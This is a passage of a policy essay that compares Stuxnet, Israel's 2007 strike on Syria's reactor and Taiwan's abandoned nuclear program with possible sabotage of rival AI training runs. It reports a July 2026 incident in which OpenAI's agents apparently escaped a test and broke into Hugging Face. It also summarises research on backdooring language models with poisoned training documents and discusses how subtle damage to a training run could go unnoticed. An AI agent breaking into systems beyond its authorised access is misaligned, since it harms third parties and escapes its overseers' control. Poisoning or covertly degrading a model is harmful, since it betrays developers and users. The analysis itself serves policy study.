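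The loss was still harmful. Twelve cascades in that module were enriching uranium in June 2009, and by November the number had already fallen to six. The plant also produced far less than its centrifuges could have in theory. After February 2010 it used more uranium gas for the same amount of product, which suggests that the centrifuges were working badly. Albright and colleagues could not say whether Stuxnet was the reason.

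Recovery took most of a year. In August 2010 six cascades in the second module were still out of use. By the IAEA's November report Iran was enriching with about 1,000 more centrifuges, bringing the total back near its August 2009 level. Then, in mid-November, Iran abruptly stopped all enrichment at Natanz for a short time without explaining why. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet had caused the halt and thought output might have fallen. Iran may also have stopped the plant to clean the worm out of its computers.

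By February 2011 the Natanz plant seemed to have recovered from Stuxnet. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a digest of a press report, describes hundreds of new centrifuges arriving to replace the lost ones, although sanctions barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment. It says the next IAEA report was expected to show output steady or slightly up over the year.

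### How far it set Iran back

It isn't certain that Stuxnet broke those centrifuges. Its code refers to a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, which matches the IR-1, and most infected computers were in Iran. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment the worm was written to attack. They considered whether a batch of badly made centrifuges could explain the breakdown, but found it odd that such machines would run for so long before failing, and called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation. Langner also concedes that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

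Estimates of the damage vary considerably. Langner put the setback at two years and claimed that destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have delayed Iran any longer, because it had so many in reserve. He notes that Pakistan still got its bomb after an earthquake destroyed 4,000 of its centrifuges in 1981. A two-year setback is hard to reconcile with the inspectors' counts, though, since the number of machines enriching recovered in about 15 months and output never visibly dropped while the centrifuges were breaking. Langner agrees that Stuxnet did not significantly reduce Iran's production. His figure could still be right as an estimate of how much bigger the plant would have been without the sabotage, but nobody can observe that.

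At the other extreme, Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, judged the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and the 2009 version of the worm neither very effective nor well timed. She also thought that the worm might have helped Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reports one of her arguments, that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise not have noticed and could then fix. Another, in a passage that Datamation quotes, is that Iran increased its nuclear potential "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back".

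Iran had more centrifuges and enriched uranium to a higher level after Stuxnet than before it. But Iran had been adding centrifuges quickly before anything broke, so the later growth is weak evidence that the sabotage helped Iran. A more interesting claim is that Stuxnet made its sponsors complacent, because a government that believes its sabotage worked may put less effort into sanctions or talks. Confirming this would require knowing what the United States and Israel would have done without Stuxnet.

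The data best support a position between these two, which Albright's institute reached in early 2011. It judged that the worm slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay the buildup of low-enriched uranium. The worm failed if the aim was to destroy all the plant's centrifuges, but it may have worked for a while if the aim was to break some of them quietly.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), political scientist Jon Lindsay used the same inspection reports to test the popular idea that cyberattacks let weak countries threaten strong ones, because attacking is cheap and the attacker is hard to identify. He concluded that weapons like Stuxnet instead slightly increase the power of strong states over weaker ones, because they are so complicated to build. He also argued that cyberattacks are most attractive when fear of retaliation deters states from more violent action.

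This last point fits the United States and China well, since each has good reason not to bomb the other, but his point about strength fits them badly. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) finds that cyberattacks have affected wars only when the attacker was far stronger than the victim. Russia and Ukraine were more evenly matched, and Russia's 2022 attacks on Ukrainian communications and power had limited effects, from which Ukraine recovered quickly. An American or Chinese AI developer would be a much harder target than Natanz was.

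### Discovery

VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian security firm, identified the worm on June 17, 2010, according to Shakarian's *Stuxnet* (2011). The older version had escaped notice for years, even though somebody uploaded a sample to a public virus-scanning site in 2007, because no antivirus company understood what it was. The 2009 version was easier to spot because it spread by itself, using previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates, which any virus researcher would recognize as unusual. Langner thinks the attackers added this ability because they had lost direct access to the plant's computers.

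Stuxnet also spread beyond Natanz. Contractors who worked there carried infected laptops to their other clients, and the worm eventually reached about 100,000 computers around the world.

The attackers lost control of Stuxnet in August 2010, when Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers they had used to monitor and update it. They couldn't have called it off either, because nothing in the code could disable it on machines it had already infected. Farwell and Rohozinski noted in *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* (2011) that the worm could do only limited damage once antidotes existed.

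Bahrami and colleagues describe the general problem that demonstrating a cyber capability allows the victim to neutralize it. A cyberweapon depends on the particular flaws and settings of its target, so unlike a bomb, it can stop working once it has been seen, or even before anyone finds it. Iran changed the layout of its cascades over time, which would have made the older attack useless.

The discovery of Stuxnet made Natanz safer from that worm, but the plant remained vulnerable. A blackout hit it in April 2021, and press reports blamed sabotage. Albright told The Intercept (2021) that he suspected the aim was to destroy centrifuges, which need to slow down gradually and can shake themselves apart if the main and backup power fail together. If he was right, the saboteurs had found another way to exploit the fragile rotors that Stuxnet had targeted.

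Aanonsen reports that strategists commonly believe Stuxnet also pushed Iran to build up its own cyber forces, which went on to use malware that erases a victim's data. In 2010, Albright's institute had warned that hostile countries might feel entitled to respond, perhaps with a modified copy of the worm.

### Training runs already break down all the time

A long training run, in which many thousands of chips work together for weeks, is the part of an AI project most like Natanz. If one chip fails, it can halt the others. While pretraining its largest Llama 3 model on roughly 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to its 2024 paper. Faulty hardware caused most of them. Other things being equal, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour.

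Like the engineers at Natanz, developers have designed their systems to tolerate these failures. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model and whatever else is needed to resume training. When something breaks, the system removes the faulty machine, loads the latest checkpoint and continues. Meta's staff had to intervene substantially only three times in those 54 days, and the cluster was doing useful training more than 90 percent of the time.

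All of Meta's interruptions took up less than a tenth of its training time. By a rough estimate, if a saboteur had secretly doubled the number of unexpected interruptions, and each new one had wasted as much time as an ordinary one, Meta would have lost at most another five or six days out of 54. To delay Meta by a month, the saboteur would have needed several times as many extra interruptions, and engineers would certainly have started asking why their cluster had become so much worse.

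Sabotage that caused a few extra crashes in AI training would pass for bad luck, but the system would also recover by itself, as it already does from routine crashes. Similarly, Iran was used to broken centrifuges at Natanz and didn't suspect an attack, but it also had thousands of spares.

Physical damage to the chips would be more serious. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of national AI competition by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. The article lists intrusions into a data center's cooling and power controls among the ways to reduce a rival's compute while leaving little evidence of who did it. Stuxnet manipulated broadly similar industrial control systems. But a data center would mostly lose time in a blackout, because chips, unlike centrifuges, have no rotors that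 break apart when the power fails. Wearing chips out slowly would hurt a developer that could not get more of them. Some AI developers are worse off in that respect than Iran, which made its own centrifuges.

### Damage that does not stop the run

A fault that makes the model worse while training continues is more worrying than one that stops training, because it is harder to notice. Such faults also happen by accident. Meta attributed six of its training interruptions to silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error.

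Checkpoints help less here, because every checkpoint saved after the problem began may contain the damage. The developer has to work out when the problem began and go back to a checkpoint from before then. The delay is therefore roughly the training done since that point plus the time it takes to find the cause, so there is almost no delay if engineers notice the problem within hours. If it begins on day 10 and they notice it on day 40, they lose 30 days of training plus the search time.

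A saboteur would want the damage to go unnoticed for a long time, so it would have to be small. Developers constantly measure how well the model predicts its training data, and they compare large runs with earlier, smaller ones. A severe problem would show up in those measurements, but a mild one might not, and the developers could conclude that their latest idea hadn't worked. Their model would then be slightly worse than it could have been. That might matter over several generations of models if nobody found out, but it wouldn't stop a project.

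MIRI's argument that developers can return to an earlier version therefore holds best for sabotage that causes crashes and least for slow, subtle damage. The attackers at Natanz faced the same trade-off and chose subtle damage, but Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing.

Iran could see that centrifuges were breaking and could replace them without knowing why, whereas a developer whose model is disappointing for unknown reasons has nothing obvious to replace. The search for a cause might set the project back more than the fault itself, especially if the developer began to distrust its own hardware, data or staff. Langner thought Stuxnet was partly meant to frustrate Iran's engineers. But software and training methods change every few months, so an attack designed for one training run may not work on the next. Langner also judged that the makers of Stuxnet must have tested it on a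 working copy of a cascade with real uranium gas. A country with its own frontier developers would have a decent test bed for sabotaging AI training, but it would still need to know a lot about how its rival trains models.

### Poisoned training data

A saboteur might also tamper with a model's training data. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in the training data of language models of several sizes. The documents taught the models to produce nonsense whenever a particular phrase appeared. A small number of documents was enough, and that number stayed nearly constant across model sizes, although most people would have expected the far larger amount of ordinary text used to train the bigger models to dilute the effect.

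Help Net Security's conclusion that contaminating a rival's training data is a low-cost method of sabotage goes well beyond what the experiments showed. The largest model had 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), far fewer than frontier models have, so the result may not hold for those. The planted behavior was also narrow and left the models otherwise working normally. The finding gives no reason to think that a few documents could make a model generally worse at mathematics or AI research. The poisoned text also has to survive the developer's filtering, and later training may weaken its effect. The University of Maryland and Sandia researchers left data poisoning out of their model and listed it for later work.

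Poisoned data would also be difficult to aim. Stuxnet checked for specific equipment before doing damage, so it could infect 100,000 computers without causing damage everywhere it spread. Developers train on text from the public web, so a document planted there could end up in the saboteur's own training data. Placing it only in a rival's private data would require access to the rival's systems, and someone with that access could probably steal the weights.

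A hidden behavior would cause no delay until somebody found it. The developer would then have to find out which of its models were affected and perhaps retrain some of them. It could lose weeks, and governments might hesitate to use its models for military work. The developer would also begin checking its data more carefully, as Iran presumably did with its computers.

### Whether AI makes cyberattacks harder to recover from

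Bahrami and colleagues think that the pattern of damage followed by quick repair is about to change. They argue that past cyberattacks were limited mainly by how many targets people could find and how much code they could write. AI could automate that work and attack continuously, causing new damage faster than the victim can repair the old. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Reversible damage would become effectively permanent if the attacker stayed ahead.

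This is a forecast, and one of its two lead authors works at Dreadnode, a firm involved in offensive AI, while the other works on AI security at Cisco. The argument seems stronger for a power grid than for a training run. Crews may need days to repair a damaged substation, but a cluster can reload a checkpoint in minutes, so an attacker would have to strike it very often to keep training from progressing. Attacks that frequent would not stay secret, because a developer whose cluster fails every few minutes knows that something is wrong and can disconnect it from outside networks. Defenders, too, can use AI to find and fix flaws.

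The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that speed, intensity and control trade off against one another in cyber operations. Stuxnet's makers gave up speed and intensity and kept most of their control until the worm spread. An attacker trying to stop a rival's intelligence recursion within weeks could not work that slowly.

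## The 2007 strike on Syria's reactor: secrecy as a way to avoid retaliation

Israel bombed Syria's reactor on September 6, 2007, and said nothing official about it for more than ten years, so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would not feel forced to strike back. Syria knew at once who had bombed it, and its news agency named Israel the next day. Iran's engineers, by contrast, did not know that anyone was attacking them while Stuxnet was breaking their centrifuges.

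The planes destroyed a nearly finished reactor at Al Kibar, in the eastern desert near the Euphrates. Much of the inside story comes from Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), a New Yorker article based on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. Many had taken part in the decisions they described, so they had some interest in making them look good.

### What the attackers knew

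The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and the CIA both failed to notice that North Korea was helping Syria build a reactor, according to The Forward's *Israel's Secret Raid On Syria's North Korean-Made Nuclear Reactor*. Israel began to suspect something in late 2006. In March 2007, Mossad agents broke into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, and copied his computer files. Other accounts put the theft in a London hotel. The files included about three dozen photographs taken inside the reactor building, some showing North Korean workers. The design resembled North Korea's own reactor at Yongbyon, a type that no other country had built in 35 years.

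After the intelligence failure over Iraq's supposed weapons, George W. Bush wanted independent confirmation. The CIA compared the photographs with satellite images, and other government experts judged them genuine. A team assigned to challenge the finding concluded that the building was either a reactor or a fake one.

Syria's purpose for the reactor was harder to establish. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told Bush that his analysts could think of no use for it except a weapons program. But they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel and no work on a warhead, so they had only "low confidence" that such a program existed. Similarly, a government watching a rival's data center could easily be sure what the building is but unsure what the people inside are trying to do.

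### The options in Washington and Jerusalem

Both governments expected the reactor to start up within months, and bombing it after that could contaminate the Euphrates. In June 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to destroy it, arguing that an American strike would also warn Iran. Few senior American officials favored an American strike. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, feared a war with Syria and its ally Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Defense Secretary Robert Gates joked that every administration got one preemptive war against a Muslim country, and this one had already used its turn.

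In July Bush proposed instead that an envoy give Assad an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Olmert refused because he thought Assad would stall until the reactor was running. Israeli officials also didn't want to lose the advantage of surprise. Elliott Abrams, a Bush adviser, said that once Assad knew he had been caught, nothing would stop him from putting a kindergarten next to the reactor or bringing in anti-aircraft weapons.

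The United States and Israel considered warning Syria first, much as deterrence theory would recommend, but Israel decided that a warning would ruin the attack. Bush did not stop Israel. According to WGBH's *Israel acknowledges having bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* (2018), his memoir suggests that he quietly approved. An Israeli general told Makovsky that Olmert never asked Bush for approval, but that Bush never told him not to attack.

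The Israeli military considered a large air strike, a smaller one and a ground raid by special forces. Officials thought Syria would be less likely to retaliate against a small, quiet attack. Psychologists who had studied Assad for years advised the military not to corner him by claiming credit. Staying silent would leave him what the planners called a "zone of denial". Few people lived near the remote reactor, which also made a quiet attack easier.

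Defense Minister Ehud Barak wanted more time to prepare for a war, but the security cabinet approved the strike on September 5. The cabinet acknowledged in its resolution that war might follow, and the military had a plan ready in case it did. That night eight planes jammed Syria's air defenses and dropped 17 tons of explosives, killing at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen.

### Seven months of silence

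Syria first said that its air defenses had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some ammunition in the desert. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building and that Syria reserved the right to retaliate. His ambassador to the United Nations still insisted that Israel had bombed nothing. Andrew Tabler, a Syria specialist who was living in Damascus, said that people there believed the government.

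Israel worked to keep the strike quiet. It briefed Egypt and Jordan and asked their leaders not to comment, and Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians. Military censors stopped Israeli journalists from reporting what they knew. By one account, Olmert also asked Turkey's prime minister to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate another reactor but planned no further attacks, and that it would not publicize the raid if Assad didn't.

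The secret leaked anyway, and by mid-October the New York Times was reporting that the target had been a reactor. But no government officially confirmed this until the Bush administration briefed Congress in April 2008. Vice President Dick Cheney had wanted to expose North Korea's role much earlier, but Rice, who was negotiating with North Korea, persuaded Bush to stay quiet. Members of the congressional intelligence committees were angry that nobody had told them.

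Other governments hardly criticized the raid. The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* contrasts this with the outcry in 1981, when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel released photographs of that strike and let its pilots give interviews. Foreign governments may have known too little about the 2007 raid to object.

### How silence helps a victim hold back

In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson explains this kind of behavior, in which governments hide military operations that the enemy can plainly see and the enemy often helps to hide them. Soviet pilots, for instance, secretly fought American pilots in the Korean War. American intelligence knew, but Washington kept quiet, partly because it feared the public would demand a wider war.

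Carson argues that both sides stay silent because they want to keep the conflict small. After a public attack, voters, generals and allies press the victim's leader to respond. If nobody confirms the attack, that pressure is weaker and the leader is freer to do nothing. The attacker also signals by its silence that it wants to stop there, and the victim signals agreement by staying silent too.

The Al Kibar strike fits this well, and the Israeli planners reasoned in almost the same way. But Assad had a special reason to keep quiet. Syria had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was hiding a reactor from the IAEA, so if he complained about the bombing, he would have to explain what Israel had bombed.

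Secrecy can have other motives. Michael Poznansky's *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020) argues that governments often hide their attempts to overthrow other governments because they lack a legal justification and don't want to look hypocritical. But Israel's legal case was weak in both 1981 and 2007, and it boasted about the first raid, so law alone doesn't explain its silence in 2007. The condemnation of the 1981 raid may still have taught Israel to be more discreet.

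It is unclear whether silence was why Syria did not retaliate. Iraq didn't retaliate for the publicized 1981 strike on its reactor either, but it was already at war with Iran. Syria also held back after the United States made the Syrian reactor public in April 2008. By then Syria and Israel had begun indirect peace talks, which continued until Israel's war in Gaza that December. Perhaps silence was only needed until tempers cooled. Or perhaps Assad, whose air defenses had not fired any missiles according to the Israelis, would have avoided a fight anyway. One case can't settle this, but the silence probably made restraint easier for a leader who already wanted it.

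### What the silence cost

With no official evidence available, the reporter Seymour Hersh could argue in the New Yorker in February 2008 that nobody had shown the site to be nuclear. EBSCO's *Israeli Air Raid on Syria, September 6, 2007* (2021) summarizes his suggestions that the raid was a message to Syria or Iran, or a test of Syrian air defenses. Syria used the time to clear the site. IAEA inspectors, admitted for one day in June 2008, found particles of man-made uranium. In May 2011 the IAEA judged it "very likely" that the building was a reactor that Syria should have declared, wording that IAEA (2012) repeats. Israel acknowledged the raid in March 2018.

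The clearest evidence of the reactor came in 2026, after Assad had fallen and Syria's new government had let inspectors dig. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that they found cooling equipment consistent with a reactor and, at a separate site, about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods. Syria had also operated a plant to make the fuel. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said the reactor was "very efficient" at producing material for weapons, though he would not judge anyone's intentions, according to *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

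The bombing destroyed the reactor but left its fuel, which stayed behind walls for almost two decades. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that difficult anyway.

Israel also dealt with the leftover material quietly. World Israel News' *Israel, Syria reach secret deal to remove nuclear material from hidden site* (2026) relays an Axios report about a storage site called Site 99, apparently the place where the inspectors found the uranium. Israel bombed the site's entrances after Assad fell in December 2024, and later told the Trump administration it might bomb again if the material stayed. The United States then negotiated a secret agreement with Damascus for the IAEA to remove it. An American official said Israel had never been on the verge of another strike.

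### A threat that only the victim hears

A secret attack limits escalation but doesn't warn other states, and deterrence works only on people who know about the threat. The three best-known cases divide up like this:

| Attack | Did the victim know who did it? | Did the attacker admit it? | Whom it could warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Yes | Yes, immediately | Everyone |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | Yes | Only after ten years | Syria, and governments that Israel briefed or that guessed |
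| Stuxnet, before its discovery | No | No | Nobody |

Al Kibar shows that secrecy and deterrence conflict less when the victim knows who attacked. Assad understood that Israel would not let him build a reactor. *Covert Communication*, a 2017 article by Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo, argues that secret operations can be credible signals because the rival usually detects them and can see what risks the attacker was willing to run. But third parties may miss the signal. Olmert had hoped that an American strike would frighten Iran, and a raid that nobody admitted was less likely to do so.

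MAIM works only if rivals understand the threat in advance. If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja want a first, mild act of sabotage to serve as a signal, but they also say MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution".

Those two claims don't fit together well. A developer that suspects sabotage but can't tell who did it may invest in better security, and the fear may slow it down. But the developer doesn't know who objects, what they object to or what it would have to stop doing. To use sabotage as a signal, a government has to let the victim work out who was responsible and accept some risk of retaliation. Israel accepted that risk against a much weaker country without nuclear weapons.

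Hendrycks and Khoja also expect that once people understand the danger of superintelligence, governments will publicly justify sabotage as self-defense against a state bidding for total power. This would help with deterrence, but it would remove the zone of denial. An American president could hardly ignore an attack on a data center that Beijing had publicly defended, and a Chinese leader could hardly ignore one that Washington had. A government might do better to threaten openly, attack quietly and explain itself only in private. Israel did roughly this in 2007, since its policy of stopping hostile neighbors from getting the bomb had been public since 1981.

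### Keeping an attack on an AI company quiet

Few people in Syria knew about Al Kibar. The reactor had no owners, customers or investors outside the government, and the press printed what Assad wanted.

American AI projects belong to companies. A visible attack on a large data center would interrupt service to outside customers, such as the companies that share Colossus 2, and those customers, investors and insurers would all ask why. A rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 also requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material to investors, though the attorney general can delay disclosure on national security grounds.

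Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, says that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but the federal bills have stalled. The voluntary White House accord that leading companies signed in September 2026 commits them to finding and fixing security problems, but it sets no deadline for reporting those problems and does not require the companies to tell a regulator.

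A quiet attack, such as one that slightly degraded a training run, might well stay secret, because the company might not want to alarm its customers and the government might not want to face calls for revenge. But secrecy would be harder to keep than it was for Assad, who needed only his own officials and state media. The company and the government would have to cooperate, and employees could leak the attack.

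Lee and Hedlin note that China's government has broad power over technology companies, so it would find it easier than the American government to stay quiet about an attack. But people who worry about MAIM usually imagine China sabotaging an American project that is ahead, and in that case the United States would be the one trying to stay quiet.

A victim of AI sabotage would also lack Assad's motive for keeping quiet. Training a powerful model isn't illegal, so a company or government could complain about sabotage without exposing a violation of its own. That might change if a state had promised not to attempt an intelligence recursion and was secretly attempting one, because publicity would then embarrass the victim as well as the attacker. A treaty against dangerous AI projects could therefore make secret sabotage less likely to escalate, since it would give cheaters a reason not to complain.

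### An attack that nobody ordered

Syria could identify its attacker from the planes. An AI developer may have much more trouble identifying its attacker, and in July 2026 even the company responsible for an attack did not know at first that it was responsible. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

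It took nine days from the start of the attack to find the likely culprit, in fairly favorable conditions. Both companies were American, OpenAI could examine its own systems, and no military response depended on the answer.

Suppose instead that an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese developer's training cluster. Chinese investigators would see skilled intruders and perhaps traces of American servers. Washington would truthfully deny involvement, but a false denial would sound the same. If the company confessed a week later that its agents had escaped from a test, Beijing might take this for a cover story. To convince Beijing, the company would have to hand over detailed records of what the agents did, which would also reveal to a rival how they work.

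Conversely, a government that had ordered sabotage could blame runaway agents, and the victim's leaders might choose to believe it because an accident wouldn't require them to retaliate. The story could then serve the same purpose as Assad's claim that Israel had bombed an unused military building, by letting both sides avoid escalation. But it could only work if the victim wanted to accept it, and repeated "accidents" would quickly make it implausible.

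Accidental attacks are the bigger problem for MAIM. A rival could mistake an attack by stray agents for a deliberate signal and might respond to a threat that no government had made. If the agents broke into several companies at once, the rival could even mistake the break-ins for the start of a larger campaign.

### The incident channel

An agreement the United States and China reached in September 2026 could help. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The name is a little misleading. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"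 dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

By November 10 the two governments were still setting up the channel. In a speech that day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Later that month Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. Neither side put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government is publicly known to have used the channel, although a confidential warning might never become public.

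A warning also has to come from someone who knows what happened. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it, so governments would have had nothing useful to send each other through a channel in those first days. Lee and Hedlin argue that the leading AI companies in both countries don't currently give their governments the information such a channel needs. The American center that tests AI models has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China divides this work among several agencies.

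A government could use the channel to tell a rival privately that an attack was over and that no more would follow, as Olmert reportedly did through Turkey, though nobody would use it to confess to deliberate sabotage. A government could also send a denial, which the rival might believe more readily if earlier warnings through the channel had proved true. The two governments would have to build that record with small incidents before they needed it for a large one.

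## Taiwan's program and Iran's scientists: people as sources and as targets

In 1988 the United States ended the nuclear weapons program of Taiwan, an ally, without bombing or sabotaging anything. The CIA's best source on the program was Chang Hsien-yi, an army colonel and deputy director of the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, the laboratory that did the work. Israel, by contrast, killed scientists in Iran's nuclear program.

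### Taiwan's bomb on demand

Taiwan's leaders began the program in 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test, because they doubted the United States would protect them forever. They wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly without having one, since a stockpile might provoke China or cost them American support. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the chief of the general staff, ordered the laboratory to get within three to six months of a weapon. The military thought it could survive a Chinese attack for about that long, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker. A research reactor bought from Canada produced plutonium in its fuel, but Taiwan still needed a plant to extract it.

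American officials had suspected all this for years. Declassified documents in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) show that they secretly confronted Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978. In September 1976 Taiwan promised that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing", which means extracting plutonium from used fuel. Within months inspectors found suspicious work at the laboratory, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted an American demand to redirect its research toward power generation. In 1978 an American team found signs of secret enrichment, and Chiang promised again. He complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

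In the 1980s Taiwan began building a secret plutonium plant anyway.

Chang agreed to talk to the CIA during a trip to the United States in 1980 and became a regular informant in 1984, according to *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Cheung's CNN report based on an interview with Chang. Every few months he met a case officer in a safe house in or near Taipei. The CIA asked him to confirm what it had heard elsewhere, describe new projects and photograph sensitive documents. Chang says that he feared a Taiwanese bomb would start a war with China and that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster hardened his view.

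On January 8, 1988, Chang's wife took their three children to Japan, expecting to visit Tokyo Disneyland. Chang flew to the United States the next day on a false passport from the CIA. That March, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) relayed reports in Taipei newspapers that he might have fled with confidential blueprints. Chang told the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis* that he took no documents, because the Americans already "had all the evidence" and needed somebody to corroborate it. Anything he had photographed would have reached the CIA earlier.

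Chiang, by then president, died a few days after Chang left. The Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, who agreed to its demands within a month. Taiwan handed over the heavy water its reactor needed and shut the reactor down. Fifty trucks filled the plutonium plant with concrete to make it unusable, using most of the island's concrete output for a day. The basic dismantling took less than a year, but removing most of the used reactor fuel took several years.

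### Why pressure worked in 1988

The United States had nearly as much leverage over Taiwan in 1977 as in 1988, but the 1977 agreement failed. One difference was that the evidence was better in 1988. Taiwan had always been able to say that its research was civilian, and Albright told Cheung that American officials "didn't know how to breach this cover story". Albright considers Chang the most important informant because Taiwan could not deny the evidence he supplied. But Taiwan also had a new president in 1988, and this time the Americans insisted on closing the reactor, so we can't tell from this case alone how much each change contributed.

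Evidence alone would not have been enough to end Taiwan's nuclear program. The Institute for Science and International Security writes that Taiwan stood to lose its closest ally, the enriched uranium for its power reactors, and imports that its military and industry needed. Albright and Stricker stress that Taiwan gave up the program even though its conflict with China remained unresolved and it did not fully trust American protection.

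Israel also had inside information about Syria's reactor, but it had no comparable hold over Assad, and it chose to bomb.

Pressure also let American specialists into the buildings to oversee the removal of Taiwan's reactor fuel, whereas the bombing of Al Kibar left Syria's fuel in the country. American officials were also discreet. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) reports that the State Department wanted to spare Taiwan public embarrassment.

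Taiwan was also an easier case than Iran because, unlike Iran in 2025, it had no finished material to hide. The BBC reports that people believed Taiwan was one or two years from a bomb, but Burr notes that it had not yet separated any plutonium. The Americans closed the plant before it produced anything.

The United States could probably repeat this with an ally that started a dangerous AI project, because the ally would need American-designed chips as Taiwan needed reactor fuel. The US would have less leverage over China because it can't threaten to cut off the best chips, which American export controls already keep from Chinese developers. MAIM is meant for rivals over whom a state has little other leverage.

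### The killings in Iran

Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four scientists and engineers linked to Iran's nuclear program and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, who later ran the country's atomic energy organization. In November 2020 Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israeli and Western officials regarded as the head of the former weapons program, was shot dead. Iran blamed Israel for these attacks. In June 2025 Israel openly killed more scientists, including Abbasi. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died.

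Zarka claimed that losing the whole group would set Iran back by years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who worked on nonproliferation, told the same agency that the blueprints would survive and that the next generation of doctoral students would work out the rest. In 2012, William Tobey, a former US nuclear security official, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that he doubted such killings could stop an established program. Iran's later progress mostly supports the skeptics. It began enriching to 60 percent five months after Fakhrizadeh died, and American estimates of how long the remaining weapon work would take got shorter between 2022 and 2023. Those estimates are rough, and nobody knows how far Iran would have come if Fakhrizadeh had lived. The 2025 killings were on a larger scale, so the earlier record may understate their effect.

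The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and it is doubtful that designing a weapon that does not yet exist counts. A scientist who belongs to the armed forces has less protection. The killings before 2025 happened outside open war, when human rights law, with few exceptions, allows a state to kill only to stop an imminent threat to life. The killings also raise moral objections, because the victims had no trial, some may not have been free to refuse the work, and bombing their homes also killed their relatives. Defenders answer that a bomb held by a government hostile to Israel could kill far more people. That argument depends on the killings preventing the bomb, and there is little evidence that they do. The killings can also make a program harder to inspect, because scientists may fear that talking to inspectors will put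 their names on a list of targets.

### What leaves with an experienced team

Killing scientists would do lasting damage if a program's most important knowledge existed only in their heads, and some of it does. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the history of nuclear weapons and their designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making the weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their distinction between explicit knowledge, which a document or computer file can carry, and tacit knowledge, which people mostly have to pass on by working together.

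Manhattan Project physicists underestimated this. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists hadn't foreseen, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent.

They concluded that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A later team would have to reinvent part of the work.

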